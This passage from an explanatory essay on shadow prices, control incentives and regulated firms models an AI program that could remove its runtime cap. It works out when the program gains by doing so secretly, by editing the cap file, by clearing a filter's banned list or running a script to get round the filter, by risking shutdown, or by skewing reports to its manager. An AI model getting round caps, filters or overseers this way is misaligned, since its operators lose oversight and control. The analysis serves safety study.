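All these cases confirm the proof about larger feasible sets, even where the multiplier poorly predicts the value of removing the restriction. The proof does not apply when other agents respond to the restriction, because their responses can change the score of every option.

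Caputo (2007), in *The Lagrange multiplier is not the shadow value of the limiting resource*, begins with one firm that maximizes its profit under a limit E on its emissions. In this case, λ has its usual meaning. He then adds a competitor and puts both firms under a single limit on their combined emissions. Each firm chooses how much to produce and how much pollution to prevent, and in a Nash equilibrium its choices are a best response to the other firm's.

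Let π(y, E) be firm 1's highest possible profit when firm 2 chooses y and the limit is E. If y stays fixed, firm 1 faces an ordinary problem for a single agent, so its profit rises with E at the rate λ. But a change in the limit also changes firm 2's equilibrium choice, y(E). Firm 1's equilibrium profit is π(y(E), E), and by the chain rule it changes at the rate

λ + (∂π/∂y) · y′(E).

Caputo calls λ the nonstrategic shadow value and the other term the strategic effect. Firm 2 makes two choices, output and abatement, so his full formula has a strategic term for each. The multiplier equals the true shadow value only if these terms add up to zero. Caputo extends the result to any number of players, assuming smooth functions and a unique equilibrium for each limit.

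The strategic effect can be large enough that loosening a restriction lowers profit even though its shadow price is positive. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, the price in pounds is 24 minus their total output, and a rule caps each firm's output at 7 units. Both produce 7, the price is £10 and each earns £70. If firm 2's output stays at 7, firm 1's profit from producing x units is 17x − x², whose slope at 7 is 3, so the shadow price λ is £3 per unit. But raising the cap lets firm 2 produce more as well, and each extra unit from firm 2 lowers the price by £1 on all 7 of firm 1's units. Firm 1's profit therefore changes by 3 − 7 = −4 pounds per unit increase in the cap, at the margin. Without the cap, each firm produces 8 units and earns £64, which is £6 less than before.

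Firm 1 would still gain if it alone were exempt. It would produce 8.5 units, firm 2 would stay at 7, and firm 1's profit would rise to £72.25. Each firm therefore has reason to seek its own exemption but oppose abolishing the rule for everyone. In a setting like this, the value of removing a restriction depends on whose restriction is removed and how the others respond.

### Gaining from a restriction on oneself

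An agent can even gain from a restriction that applies to nobody else. In bargaining, "weakness is often strength", as the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who negotiates through an agent whose board of directors has authorized at most $16,000. The directors cannot meet again for months, and the seller knows all this.

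To turn the example into a small game, suppose the house is worth $15,000 to the seller, who names a price of either $16,000 or $19,000. The buyer then accepts or refuses. The table gives the buyer's gain.

| Seller's price | Buyer free to pay more | Buyer limited to $16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | Buys and gains $4,000 | Buys and gains $4,000 |
| $19,000 | Buys and gains $1,000 | Cannot buy and gains $0 |

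At a fixed price of either $19,000 or $16,000, the limit leaves the buyer no better off, as the proof for a single agent requires. But the limit changes the price the seller asks for. The seller would gain $4,000 from a sale at $19,000 and $1,000 from a sale at $16,000. Without the limit, the seller asks for $19,000 and gets it. The seller asks for only $16,000 when the buyer has the limit, because a higher price would mean no sale. The limit therefore raises the buyer's gain from $1,000 to $4,000, and its removal value is −$3,000.

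The advantage depends on the seller knowing about the limit. Schelling calls the device a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. A seller who doesn't know about the limit asks for $19,000, and the sale falls through. The buyer misses out on the $1,000 that a buyer without the limit would have gained, so the removal value of a hidden limit is +$1,000.

The buyer benefits from the limit only if it is also hard to undo. If the agent can telephone the directors and get a higher limit, the seller asks for $19,000 and waits for the agent to call. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) likewise notes that easily reversed commitments will not win large concessions. Timing also matters, because removing the limit before the seller names a price costs the buyer $3,000, while removing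 it after the seller has irrevocably asked for $19,000 gains the buyer $1,000.

Other people may have a stronger reason to lift such a restriction than the agent it restricts. In another version of Schelling's example, the buyer bets a third party $5,000 that the price will not exceed $16,000. The seller could then offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling also points out that both sides can commit themselves. If the seller has already made a binding commitment to $19,000, no price satisfies both commitments and neither side gains anything.

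The Academy describes two countries in dispute over a territory, each of which would rather lose it than fight. If one country can visibly bind itself to mobilize its army if and only if the other does, neither mobilizes, because the other now knows that mobilizing would probably bring war. The Academy also cites work by Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit on firms that build expensive plants with low running costs. Such a plant commits the firm to high output. Competitors may respond by holding back, so the firm's profit can rise even if its average cost does too.

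Schelling finds the same logic in a corporation's "right" to be sued, which lets it make promises that lenders and customers can rely on. A safeguard could benefit an AI system similarly. Suppose operators let the program run every night with its 4-hour cap, but only one night a week without it. The program scores 7 × 64 = 448 points a week with the cap and 100 without it, so it would lose 348 points by openly removing the cap. If it could remove the cap without the operators noticing, it would score 700 points a week, a gain of 252. The operators' trust therefore makes the cap worth keeping only if they can tell whether it is still in place.

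## From the value of relaxing a restriction to an incentive to do it

A program can gain 252 points a week by secretly removing its cap only if it has a way to remove the cap, and that calculation doesn't show that it has one. The argument about safeguards assumes that the program has a way to do this (premise 3) and that it would lose less by doing it than it would gain (premise 4).

A shadow price comes from comparing two problems. In the running example, a program that runs for x hours scores 20x − x² points, and its cap is 4 hours. The shadow price λ = 12 comes from comparing this problem with one whose cap is slightly higher. An analyst can switch between the two by changing the cap. The program can't, because it chooses only x, and x can't exceed 4 hours. It takes the cap as given, as it does the length of the night. Its best choice is 4 hours whether or not it knows λ.

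An incentive to relax the cap can arise only if the cap depends on something that the program does.

### Effort that moves the limit

Suppose the program can spend effort m on its cap. The effort costs c(m) points and leaves the program with a cap of b(m) hours, where c(0) = 0 and b(0) = 4. The program now faces a larger problem with two choices, x and m:

maximize f(x) − c(m) subject to x ≤ b(m).

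It can solve this problem in two stages. For any effort m, the best score it can reach is v(b(m)), as in the original problem with a cap of b(m). It therefore needs the effort that maximizes

v(b(m)) − c(m).

By the chain rule, a little more effort changes this net score at the rate λ · b′(m) − c′(m), where λ is the shadow price at the current cap. The program gains by starting if

λ · b′(0) > c′(0).

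Here b′(0) is the number of hours gained per unit of effort, starting from zero effort. Multiplying by λ converts those hours into points, and c′(0) is the number of points lost per unit of effort, from the same starting point.

Suppose the operators sell extra hours at 6 points each. Effort m is then the number of hours bought, so b(m) = 4 + m and c(m) = 6m. The first hour is worth buying because λ is 12 at the original cap of 4 hours, which is more than the price of 6. The program keeps buying until λ = 20 − 2b falls to 6, at a cap of 7 hours. It pays 18 points for 3 hours, scores 91 and keeps 73, which is 9 more than the 64 it had before. At a price of 14 points an hour it buys nothing, because even the first few minutes are worth only 12 points an hour and later ones are worth less.

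The program that buys 3 hours still has an active cap, and λ is still 6. A system with a positive shadow price may therefore already have loosened the limit as far as was worthwhile, so the price doesn't show that the system overlooked a way to loosen it or declined to use one. Economists also use the condition in reverse, to estimate what a rule costs a firm from what the firm pays to loosen it.

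### Fixed costs, large jumps and risk

The condition for starting settles whether the program should use the lever at all if v(b) and b(m) are concave and c(m) is convex. The net score is then concave in m, so if the first bit of effort doesn't pay, no larger amount does. Without these assumptions, the program has to compare totals. It should use the lever if, for some m,

v(b(m)) − v(b(0)) > c(m).

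In the following table, the second column is what someone would predict from λ = 12 alone. The third is the net gain if the program uses the lever in the best possible way.

| Lever | Prediction from λ | Net gain | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra hours at 6 points each | Use it | 9 | Raises the cap to 7 hours |
| Extra hours at 14 points each | Leave it | Negative | Nothing |
| Extra hours at 6 points each, after a fee of 10 | Use it | −1 | Nothing |
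| Effort at 6 points a unit, giving a cap of 4 + m² hours | Leave it | About 22 | Raises the cap above 9 hours |
| One edit, costing 50 points, that removes the cap | Use it | −14 | Nothing |

The fee might represent the work of writing an application before the program can buy any time. With the fee included, 3 extra hours add 27 points and subtract 28, a net loss of 1 point. The shadow price doesn't reflect this loss, because it describes only the next small step after the program has paid the fee. If one fee also gave access on every later night, the program would recover it on the second night, so whether the extra time is worthwhile also depends on how many nights the program's objective covers.

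In the fourth row, early effort achieves little, perhaps because the program must first learn how the scheduler works. A tenth of a unit of effort subtracts 0.6 points and adds about 0.12. But 2 units subtract 12 points, raise the cap to 8 hours and add 32. A planner that tries small steps and keeps only those with a net gain would give up, while one that evaluates the whole plan would go ahead.

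The prediction in the last row relies on the linear estimate of 72 points, which is twice the true value of removing the restriction. The linear estimate can also be too low. A 5-hour cap on a program that can run only for 0, 4 or 8 hours has a shadow price of zero, but removing the cap yields a net gain of 22 points after 10 points are deducted for the edit.

An attempt to relax a restriction may also fail. Suppose that trying to remove the 4-hour cap doesn't itself reduce the score, that success lets the program score 100, and that failure leads the operators to shut it down with a score of 0. If the chance of success is p, the attempt has an expected score of 100p. The program scores 64 if it leaves the cap alone, so it tries to remove the cap only if p is above 64%.

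More generally, if failure costs the program F points compared with leaving the cap alone, an attempt pays when

36p > F(1 − p).

If the operators respond to a failed attempt by only restoring the cap, F is zero and any chance of success is worth taking. Shutdown raises F to 64, but the threat is a weaker deterrent when the cap is tighter. At a cap of 1 hour, the program scores only 19, so it would risk shutdown whenever its chance of success was above 19%. At a cap of 9 hours, it scores 99 and would need a chance above 99%. Tightening a cap therefore increases what the program could gain by removing it and reduces what it has to lose.

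If the program has no way to relax the restriction, b(m) is 4 for every m and any effort to do so is wasted. The program therefore makes no such effort, although λ is still 12 and the removal value is still 36.

### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

Researchers at DeepMind and several universities have studied the same distinction with causal influence diagrams, including in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). A causal influence diagram has nodes joined by arrows. In the simplest kind, one node is the agent's decision D, at least one is a utility node U, whose value the agent tries to maximize, and the rest are variables such as the weather or a cap. An arrow means that one node directly affects another. An arrow into the decision means the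 agent observes that variable before choosing.

A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could do better by setting X itself. In symbols,

max E[U] < max E[U when g sets X].

E is the expected value. On the left, the agent chooses only its policy, its rule for turning observations into decisions. On the right, it also chooses g, a new rule for determining X from whatever already affects X. The definition requires only that the right side be larger. The cap in the running example has positive value of control because the program scores 64 with its current cap and would score 100 if it could set the cap. The difference, 36, is the removal value.

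The 2019 paper quotes Shachter and Heckerman's older description of the value of control as the most a decision maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control the variable. By this description, full control of its cap is worth 36 points to the program.

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after seeing a weather forecast and noticing whether his newspaper has arrived. He would gain from controlling the weather, since it affects the grass, and from making the forecast more accurate. He would gain nothing from controlling the newspaper's arrival, because it could affect the grass only through his decision and provides no useful information for that decision.

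In the graphical test for value of control, we first delete every arrow that brings the agent an observation it can ignore without loss. Positive value of control for X is then possible if and only if the arrows still lead from X to a utility node.

Mr Jones cannot change the weather, however much he would gain from doing so. The 2019 paper used the term "intervention incentive" for any variable with positive value of control. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that this overstates the incentives that shape an agent's choices. By that definition, a chess program always has an intervention incentive for its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it cannot cause it. They therefore proposed a narrower concept, which the 2021 paper calls an instrumental control incentive.

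The definition relies on a thought experiment. Everitt and colleagues describe it as giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. Suppose the second copy stays at the agent's best option while the first switches to some alternative d. If X_d is the value that X then takes, X has an instrumental control incentive when, under every optimal policy, some d makes

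E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U].

An instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if arrows lead from D to X and from X to U. Without a path from D to X, X takes the same value whatever the agent decides, so switching the first copy changes nothing. Without a path from X to U, the switch may change X, but it doesn't affect the score.

The 2021 paper applies both tests to a system that recommends posts to a user and tries to maximize clicks. Its diagram contains the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, the user's opinions after seeing the posts, and the clicks. All of these can have positive value of control. Only the later opinions and the clicks can have an instrumental control incentive, because the posts cannot affect the user's original opinions. For example, the system might show posts that stir strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably.

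Designers can break either half of the path from decision to variable to utility. The 2019 paper illustrates this with the counterfactual oracle, Stuart Armstrong's proposal for systems that answer questions. A system rewarded for correct predictions could gain by predicting that a company will go bankrupt, if the prediction scares off investors and so comes true. In Armstrong's scheme, the operators toss a biased coin after each question. If it lands one way, they read the answer but fix the reward at zero, so the state of the world no longer affects the reward. If it lands the other way, they reward accuracy but nobody reads the answer, so the system would still gain from controlling the world but can't do so through its answer.

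### How the diagrams relate to λ

Suppose the running program chooses only its effort m, and the scheduler then gives it the best run that the cap permits. Effort affects the score in two ways. It raises the cap, which changes the running time and therefore the score, and it also lowers the score directly. The condition λ · b′(0) > c′(0) compares these two effects at zero effort. Here b′(0) is the rate at which effort raises the cap, λ is the rate at which raising the cap raises the score, and c′(0) is the rate at which effort directly lowers the score.

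An instrumental control incentive concerns only the effect on the score that runs through the cap, so it can exist even when the program would lose by using the lever. Suppose each extra hour the program buys takes 14 points off its score. If the cap alone responded as though the program had bought 3 hours, the score would be 91 instead of 64, so the cap meets the definition. The program still does best to buy no hours, because 3 hours would add 27 points and take off 42. The definition also covers influence in either direction. A program whose only lever tightens its cap has the incentive too, because a cap of 3 hours would change its score from 64 to 51, but it has no reason to use the lever. An instrumental control incentive is therefore close to premise 3, with the added condition that the influence matters to the score, and it leaves premise 4 open.

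The two graphical tests are also more reliable when they rule an incentive out than when they allow one. No choice of numbers can produce the incentive if the path is missing, but a path guarantees only that at least one choice would, and the actual numbers may not. The 2019 paper notes that the tests can therefore overestimate incentives, though it expects that almost all probability distributions would produce an incentive wherever the graph permits one. Slack limits are a common exception. A 12-hour cap has no effect on a program that would use only 10 hours, and neither does changing the cap to 11 or 13 hours.

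Everitt and colleagues concede in the 2021 paper that graphs do not help with "the relative strength of different incentives". Suppose two copies of the program, one with a 4-hour cap and the other with a 9-hour cap, can each remove their cap with one edit that carries a 10-point penalty. Their diagrams are identical. Removing the cap would gain the first copy 36 points, so it makes the edit. The second would gain only 1 point, so it does not. The shadow prices, 12 and 2, correctly indicate which copy has more to gain.

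A shadow price doesn't indicate whether an optimizer has any way to relax a restriction. Suppose two copies of an optimizer each have a 4-hour cap, and only one has permission to edit the file that sets its cap. The shadow price λ is 12 for both, but only the copy with permission can have an incentive to relax its cap.

### Four restrictions and their levers

A program that trades shares may lose points for every millisecond its orders spend in a cable. A higher speed of light would raise its score, so this limit has a positive, possibly large, shadow price. But no decision can change the speed of light, so b′(m) is zero for every kind of effort and the program has no incentive to try to relax the limit. The 2019 paper makes the same point about gravity, which people might wish were weaker. The program may still move its computers nearer to the exchange, which reduces the delay without changing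 the speed of light.

A program can sometimes influence a budget that looks equally fixed because someone else controls it. Suppose a manager sets a cap each evening on how long the program may run, and the program has no access to the setting. If the manager reads the program's reports, the program can still affect the cap through them. Raising the cap from 4 hours to 7 is worth 27 points, so a report that raises the chance of this from 10% to 30% is worth 5.4 points. The program gains by writing the report if doing so loses fewer points than that. *The Veto Variable* notes that earlier work represents a human veto in the same way, as a control incentive on a human's decision. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry is that an advanced AI system would manipulate its overseer to obtain reward. Everitt and colleagues likewise interpret this as an instrumental control incentive on the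 overseer's behaviour.

The diagram is the same whether the report is accurate or deceptive. To remove the incentive entirely, the manager would have to set the budget without using anything the program can affect, which would also mean ignoring accurate reports.

The figure of 5.4 points assumes that the manager keeps responding to reports in the same way. Everitt and colleagues warn that analysing a single decision treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, although people adapt. A manager who discovers that the program exaggerates may ignore its reports or lower the cap, and then b(m) becomes flat or falls as m rises.

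The simplest case for the argument is a cap stored in a file that the program can edit. If an edit costs 1 point and always succeeds, the program gains 35 points. Operators can withdraw permission to edit the file, which makes b′(m) zero if the program has no other way to change it. They can also monitor the file, which leaves the edit possible but raises its cost, as in the example where the program tries only if its chance of success is above 64%. Neither response changes λ. The gain of 35 assumes, as premise 5 requires, that the program's objective has no term that counts against editing the file.

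The fourth restriction applies to the search itself. Suppose the program is allowed to edit the file, but a filter deletes any plan that edits it before the search scores the plans. Without the filter, the search would find the edit and gain 35 points, so the filter has a positive removal value. The search can remove the filter only if some plan that changes the filter survives it. If the filter also deletes every such plan, none of the options the search compares would change the filter. The filter then has positive value of control but no instrumental control incentive, like the speed of light, although the obstacle here is the list of options rather than physics or permissions.

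It is easy to leave gaps in such a filter. If it reads its list of banned actions from a second file that the program is allowed to edit, a plan that covers several nights can clear the list on the first night and edit the cap on the second. The two edits lose 1 point each, which is small compared with the 36 points gained on every night that follows. A filter that searches plans for the name of the cap file may also miss a plan that runs a script to make the same edit. Running the script is then a substitute that gets round the filter and a lever on the cap.

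Carey and colleagues also warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable matters in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. A program with no path to its cap may still have a path to the number of other machines that work on its problem, and adding machines could achieve much the same as adding hours.

### Levers the agent does not know about

In each of these cases, the diagram shows what the agent's decision can really affect, which may differ from what the agent believes it can affect. Everitt and colleagues list this among the limits of their 2019 method, noting that incentives often depend as much on an agent's beliefs as on how the world is.

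Suppose the program could edit its cap but has never learned that the file exists. Someone who knew everything about the computer would draw a path from the program's decision to the cap, but the program only compares running times and chooses 4 hours. If the value of removing the cap rose from 36 points to 3,600, the program would still choose 4 hours. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a proposal for building incentives into long-running personal assistants, says that an incentive has "zero elasticity" if it does not enter the agent's decision problem, meaning that changing the incentive's size does not change what the agent does.

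The designers may be wrong about how the system works, too. The 2019 paper mentions a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in the game *Super Mario World* makes the console run arbitrary code. In principle, an agent could use this to give itself maximum reward without completing the game. A diagram based on the rules of the game would have no arrow from the moves to the mechanism that calculates the reward, and an analyst who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the agent cannot tamper with its reward.

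An agent that learns by trial and error may not need to represent the lever explicitly. If its random moves happen to trigger the fault and its reward jumps, training makes those moves more likely. The agent can learn to use the lever reliably without ever representing how the moves affect the reward. For such an agent, "not in its model" means only that it has not yet tried the action often enough to learn from it.

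The program can also make the opposite mistake and edit an obsolete file because it wrongly predicts that doing so will relax its cap. The edit does not raise its score, but the program has still acted on the incentive it predicted. Operators who see the edit learn something about how the program would treat a file that does set its cap.

If the program discovers the real file on its hundred-and-first night, that information alone can change its behaviour abruptly. Its objective, its cap and the shadow price are the same as on the night before. It left the cap alone for the first hundred nights because it had no information about how to change it, so those nights are weak evidence about what it will do now. To get better evidence, operators need to observe the program when it has information about a way to relax the cap and predicts a gain from doing so.

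The program may also have an incentive to search for ways to remove the cap before it knows of any. Suppose that searching the computer lowers the program's score by s points and has a 1% chance of finding a way to remove the cap permanently without losing any more points. If the program's objective covers only the current night, the expected gain from searching, before subtracting s, is 0.36 points. If it covers the next 30 nights, the expected gain is 10.8 points, so the program gains by searching whenever s is less than 10.8. This calculation applies only if the program considers searching as an option, which a program that chooses only its running time does not.

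## Regulated firms that move the limit by changing what it is computed from

A program can raise its cap without editing it if the operators calculate the cap from something the program controls. Regulated firms have worked under such limits for decades. An electricity company's permitted profit depends on how much equipment it owns, and a carmaker's fuel-economy target may depend on how heavy its cars are. Such a firm can loosen its limit without breaking or rewriting any rule, and economists have tried to measure how often firms do this.

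### Profit limits that rise with capital

Electricity and gas companies often hold a local monopoly, so governments limit what they may charge. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) describes the American procedure. In a proceeding called a rate case, a state commission reviews a company's costs and sets prices that should cover them plus a percentage return on the company's capital, meaning its power lines, pipes, buildings and other equipment. A company with $10 billion of capital and an approved return of 8% may collect $800 million a year to pay its lenders and shareholders. With $11 billion of capital, it could collect $880 million.

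Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, modelled a firm under this kind of rule and applied the model to the American telephone and telegraph industry. The firm uses capital K and labour L, where labour stands for all running costs. Its revenue is R(K, L), the wage is w, and each pound of capital costs r a year. After paying for labour, the firm may keep at most s a year for each pound of capital, where s is greater than r. Its problem is

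maximize R(K, L) − wL − rK subject to R(K, L) − wL ≤ sK.

The left side of the constraint is the firm's operating surplus, which is revenue minus labour costs. The limit on the right side grows with K, which the firm chooses.

Suppose r is 8% and s is 10%. While the limit is active, the firm's profit is (s − r)K, or 2p a year for each pound of capital. Another pound of capital raises the permitted surplus by 10p and costs 8p, so adding capital meets the condition for using a lever.

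Suppose capital costs the firm 8% a year, and the largest surplus it can earn with K million pounds of capital is 0.14K − 0.00004K² million pounds a year. An unregulated firm would hold £750 million of capital, earn a surplus of £82.5 million (a return of 11%) and make a profit of £22.5 million. Under the 10% limit, the same capital allows a surplus of only £75 million and a profit of £15 million. If the firm buys another £250 million of capital, its surplus rises to £100 million, exactly 10% of the new total, and its profit rises to £20 million. The last pound of that capital earns only 6p a year and costs 8p, but buying it raises the limit. The firm stops there because more capital would raise the limit above what it can earn.

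The Lagrangian gives the general result. It is

R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK).

Let R_K and R_L be the extra revenue from a little more capital and a little more labour. At the best choice, the derivatives with respect to labour and capital are both zero:

(1 − λ)(R_L − w) = 0

(1 − λ)R_K = r − λs.

The first condition gives R_L = w, as in an unregulated firm. The second can be rearranged as

R_K = r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ).

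An unregulated firm stops buying capital when R_K falls to r. The regulated firm continues until R_K reaches the lower value on the right, so it acts as if capital were cheaper than it is. With r = 8%, s = 10% and λ = 0.5, the effective cost of capital is 6%. The firm could produce the same output more cheaply with less capital and more labour.

The multiplier here is measured in pounds of profit per pound added to the limit. If the regulator let the firm keep £1 more than 10% of its capital, the firm's maximum profit would rise by 50p. The firm would lose the other 50p because it would respond by holding £25 less capital, on which it earns a margin of 2p per pound.

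| Permitted return s | Capital held | Profit | λ | Effective cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% or more | £750m | £22.5m | 0 | 8% |
| 10% | £1,000m | £20m | 0.5 | 6% |
| 9% | £1,250m | £12.5m | 0.8 | 4% |

As the table shows, lowering s towards r makes the distortion worse, because the limit becomes tighter and λ rises. At s = r the firm makes no profit whatever it does, so it has no reason to keep costs down. The university lecture notes *The Averch-Johnson Effect* list several false versions of the result, including the popular account that firms overinvest because s is generous and would stop if regulators brought it closer to r. The notes also reject the claims that a regulated firm must produce more than an unregulated monopolist and must use more capital per worker than one. The theorem compares the firm only with the cheapest way of producing its own output.

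Averch and Johnson also concluded that the firm has an incentive to expand into other regulated markets, even at a long-run loss. Suppose the firm with an effective cost of 6% can invest in a neighbouring market where capital earns 7%. Each pound invested there loses 1p a year, but it also raises the permitted surplus by 10p and uses up only 7p of that increase, leaving 3p of room for higher earnings in the original market. At λ = 0.5 that room is worth 1.5p, which exceeds the 1p loss. They warned that such a firm could drive out competitors with lower costs.

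These results require a profit-maximizing monopolist, a regulator that enforces the limit continuously, and a rule that counts all capital, useful or not. They also require 0 < λ < 1. The multiplier λ is positive if the limit is binding, which requires s to be below the return an unregulated firm would earn. If λ equalled 1, the condition for capital would reduce to s = r. Since λ is zero when the limit just begins to bind and changes smoothly as s falls, it stays below 1 as long as s is above r.

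Two of these assumptions may not fully hold for real regulators. According to the lecture notes, regulators may audit investment projects, which stops a company from earning a return on useless equipment. A company that wants higher prices must also apply for them and wait. In the meantime it has to make its profit at the old prices, so it has more reason to stay efficient.

### Whether power companies buy too much capital

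Four economists tested the model on American electricity companies in the 1970s. Courville (1974), in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry*, examined a cross-section of power plants and reported strong confirmation of the model. Spann (1974) found the same bias towards capital. Petersen (1975), in *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects*, tested the table's less obvious prediction that total costs and capital's share of them both rise as the permitted return approaches the cost of capital, and his results also favoured the model. Boyes (1976) found no evidence of the effect.

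McKay (1978), in *Two Essays on the Economics of Electricity Supply*, argued that all four had misread the industry. Their basic data came from Federal Power Commission reports, which gave each plant's output, fuel use, fuel price and total cost. An electricity company has to meet demand at every moment, so it needs spare capacity for peaks and breakdowns, which costs money without replacing any fuel. Capital replaces fuel only when a company pays for a plant that turns more of the fuel's heat into electricity, and a plant's total cost or capacity doesn't separate the two kinds of spending. McKay therefore tested whether plants were too efficient for their output and the prices they faced, and he found no bias towards capital.

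McKay did not rule out the effect. A company runs its newest and most efficient plants hardest, so any excess capital would show up mainly in older, idle plants, which none of the studies examined. A coal plant built beside a mine is also ambiguous evidence, because its transmission lines add to the company's capital but it may be the cheapest way to supply a town. He thought settling the question would require much more detailed data. The three favourable results from the 1970s are therefore weak evidence.

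The economist Paul Joskow questioned how the model describes regulators. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis cite his 1974 work for the idea that regulators try to avoid the political cost of higher prices, instead of setting prices that follow underlying costs. If its other costs were falling, a company with such a regulator might earn a high return for years, and it would gain little from equipment that forced it to ask for a price rise. Averch later accepted part of this point, writing in a dictionary entry, *Averch–Johnson Effect* (2018), that actual outcomes depend as much on political and bureaucratic necessity as on economic analysis.

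The best recent evidence comes from four decades of rate cases for all the major investor-owned electricity and gas companies in the United States. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that over the past three decades regulators approved returns on shareholders' money between one and five percentage points above what investors required. They also compare each company with itself at different times. In the published version of the study, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026) find that a return one percentage point higher is associated with 2–4% more capital. They could not establish that the higher return causes the increase, because they had no source of random variation in returns and had ruled out the several statistical methods they considered for isolating cause and effect.

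This result supports the idea that companies buy more capital when it earns them more, but it contradicts the strict model, in which a higher permitted return goes with less capital, as the table shows. The two probably differ because companies can't add capital as freely as they can in the model. If each project takes effort to justify to a commission, a larger margin, s − r, makes more projects worth that effort. On this reading, companies still move their limit by adding capital, but Averch and Johnson's formula doesn't describe how far they move it.

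The same companies also influence s. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis find that approved returns rise quickly when the cost of capital rises and fall slowly when it falls, partly because companies wait longer to start a new rate case when the existing return favours them. They estimate that excess returns cost American consumers about $7 billion a year, most of which is the higher return on capital that the companies would have owned anyway. They call the distortion of investment "largely second order" for consumers, and note that other problems, such as permitting barriers, push companies towards investing too little.

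### Fuel-economy targets that fall with weight

Rules whose limit depends on a feature of the product provide a clearer test. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, study rules that target one characteristic but adjust the target according to another, which they call the attribute. American fuel-economy rules set easier targets for cars with a larger footprint, the area between the four tyres. Efficiency standards allow larger refrigerators to use more electricity, and many labour and environmental laws exempt small firms.

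In their model, a car has fuel economy e and attribute a, and the rule is

e ≥ σ(a) + κ.

Here κ sets the overall strictness and σ(a) adjusts the target to the attribute. Let F(a, e) be the car's value to its buyer and C(a, e) the cost of making it. In a competitive market, the car that gets built maximizes F − C subject to the rule. At that choice,

∂F/∂a − ∂C/∂a = λσ′(a).

Without the rule, the right side would be zero, and carmakers would stop adding weight once another kilogram cost more than buyers thought it was worth. If the target falls as weight rises, σ′(a) is negative, and the rule works like a subsidy of λ|σ′(a)| for an extra kilogram. Carmakers then add weight until the last kilogram costs that much more than buyers think it is worth.

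Japan's targets fall in steps as weight increases. Under the standard in force until 2010, a car just below 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, while a car of exactly 1,520 kilograms had a target of 10.5. Each manufacturer had to meet the average of its cars' targets. Adding weight lowered a car's target only if the car crossed a threshold, so Ito and Sallee looked for cars bunched at the thresholds.

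They used official data on every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, sorted by weight into groups 10 kilograms wide. In the years up to 2008, each threshold had more than twice as many models as the weights around it. To estimate how many models there would have been without bunching, they fitted a smooth curve to the number of models at all other weights. The 1,520-kilogram group had 3.75 times as many models as the curve implied, and the 2,020-kilogram group had about 8.5 times as many. A new standard introduced in 2009 set the thresholds at different weights, and the bunches moved to the new thresholds. That shift is hard to explain by buyers' or engineers' preferences for particular weights.

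Ito and Sallee estimate that the rule made about 10% of Japanese models heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. The estimate may be too low, because they assume that no car moved up by more than one step. Kei-cars, the smallest class, provide a further check. Their weights fall where the new targets are almost flat, so extra weight would barely have relaxed their targets. Most kei-cars that qualified for a new subsidy based on the same targets did so by improving their fuel economy while losing a little weight, whereas most larger cars that qualified gained weight. Kei-cars may differ in other ways, such as having buyers who care more about fuel, but the formula predicts this contrast when σ′(a) is close to zero for kei-cars.

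Heavier cars use more fuel, which works against the purpose of the rule, and are more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee make what they call a back-of-the-envelope estimate that the safety cost is about $2,000 per affected car, or $1 billion a year.

They also asked whether a flat target would have been better. They used carmakers' redesigns of 675 models between 2008 and 2012 to estimate the cost of changing a car's weight and fuel economy. They then simulated three rules that all produce the same average fuel saving.

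| Rule applied to every car | Cost per car | Part due to changed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Target that depends on weight | $1,843 | $524 |
| Flat target, no trading | $3,590 | $0 |
| Flat target with tradable credits | $731 | $0 |

The flat target without trading costs nearly twice as much as the weight-based one, even though it does not change cars' weight. It requires expensive changes to large cars and none to small cars that already comply. With trading, makers of cars that miss the target buy credits from makers of cars that beat it, so improvements happen where they are cheapest. The ratios depend on the estimates. The revised study, Ito and Sallee (2018), again finds that the rule made cars heavier. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) reports that, in the revised study, the weight-based standard costs twice as much as a flat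 one with trading.

### The common mechanism

The power company and the carmaker follow the same formula. Each has a limit that depends on a feature it chooses, and each takes that feature past the point where it pays for itself. At the best choice, the loss on the last unit of the feature equals

shadow price × effect of that unit on the limit.

For a car, the effect of another kilogram is how much it lowers the target. For the power company, the effect of another pound of capital is smaller than the rise in the limit, because capital also raises the surplus that the limit restricts. Another pound raises the limit by 10p and the surplus by 6p, so it adds 4p of room. Multiplying this by the shadow price of 0.5 gives 2p, the difference between the 8p the last pound costs and the 6p it earns.

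The distortion disappears if the limit is slack or does not depend on the feature. Otherwise, the total loss also depends on how easily the firm can change the feature. Ito and Sallee approximate this loss as the area of a triangle, which grows with the square of the distortion, so doubling the shadow price would roughly quadruple the loss.

Where the limit moves in steps, as in Japan, a carmaker has to compare totals instead. A car 20 kilograms short of a threshold is therefore a better candidate for extra weight than one 200 kilograms short.

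### An AI agent whose allowance depends on its own choices

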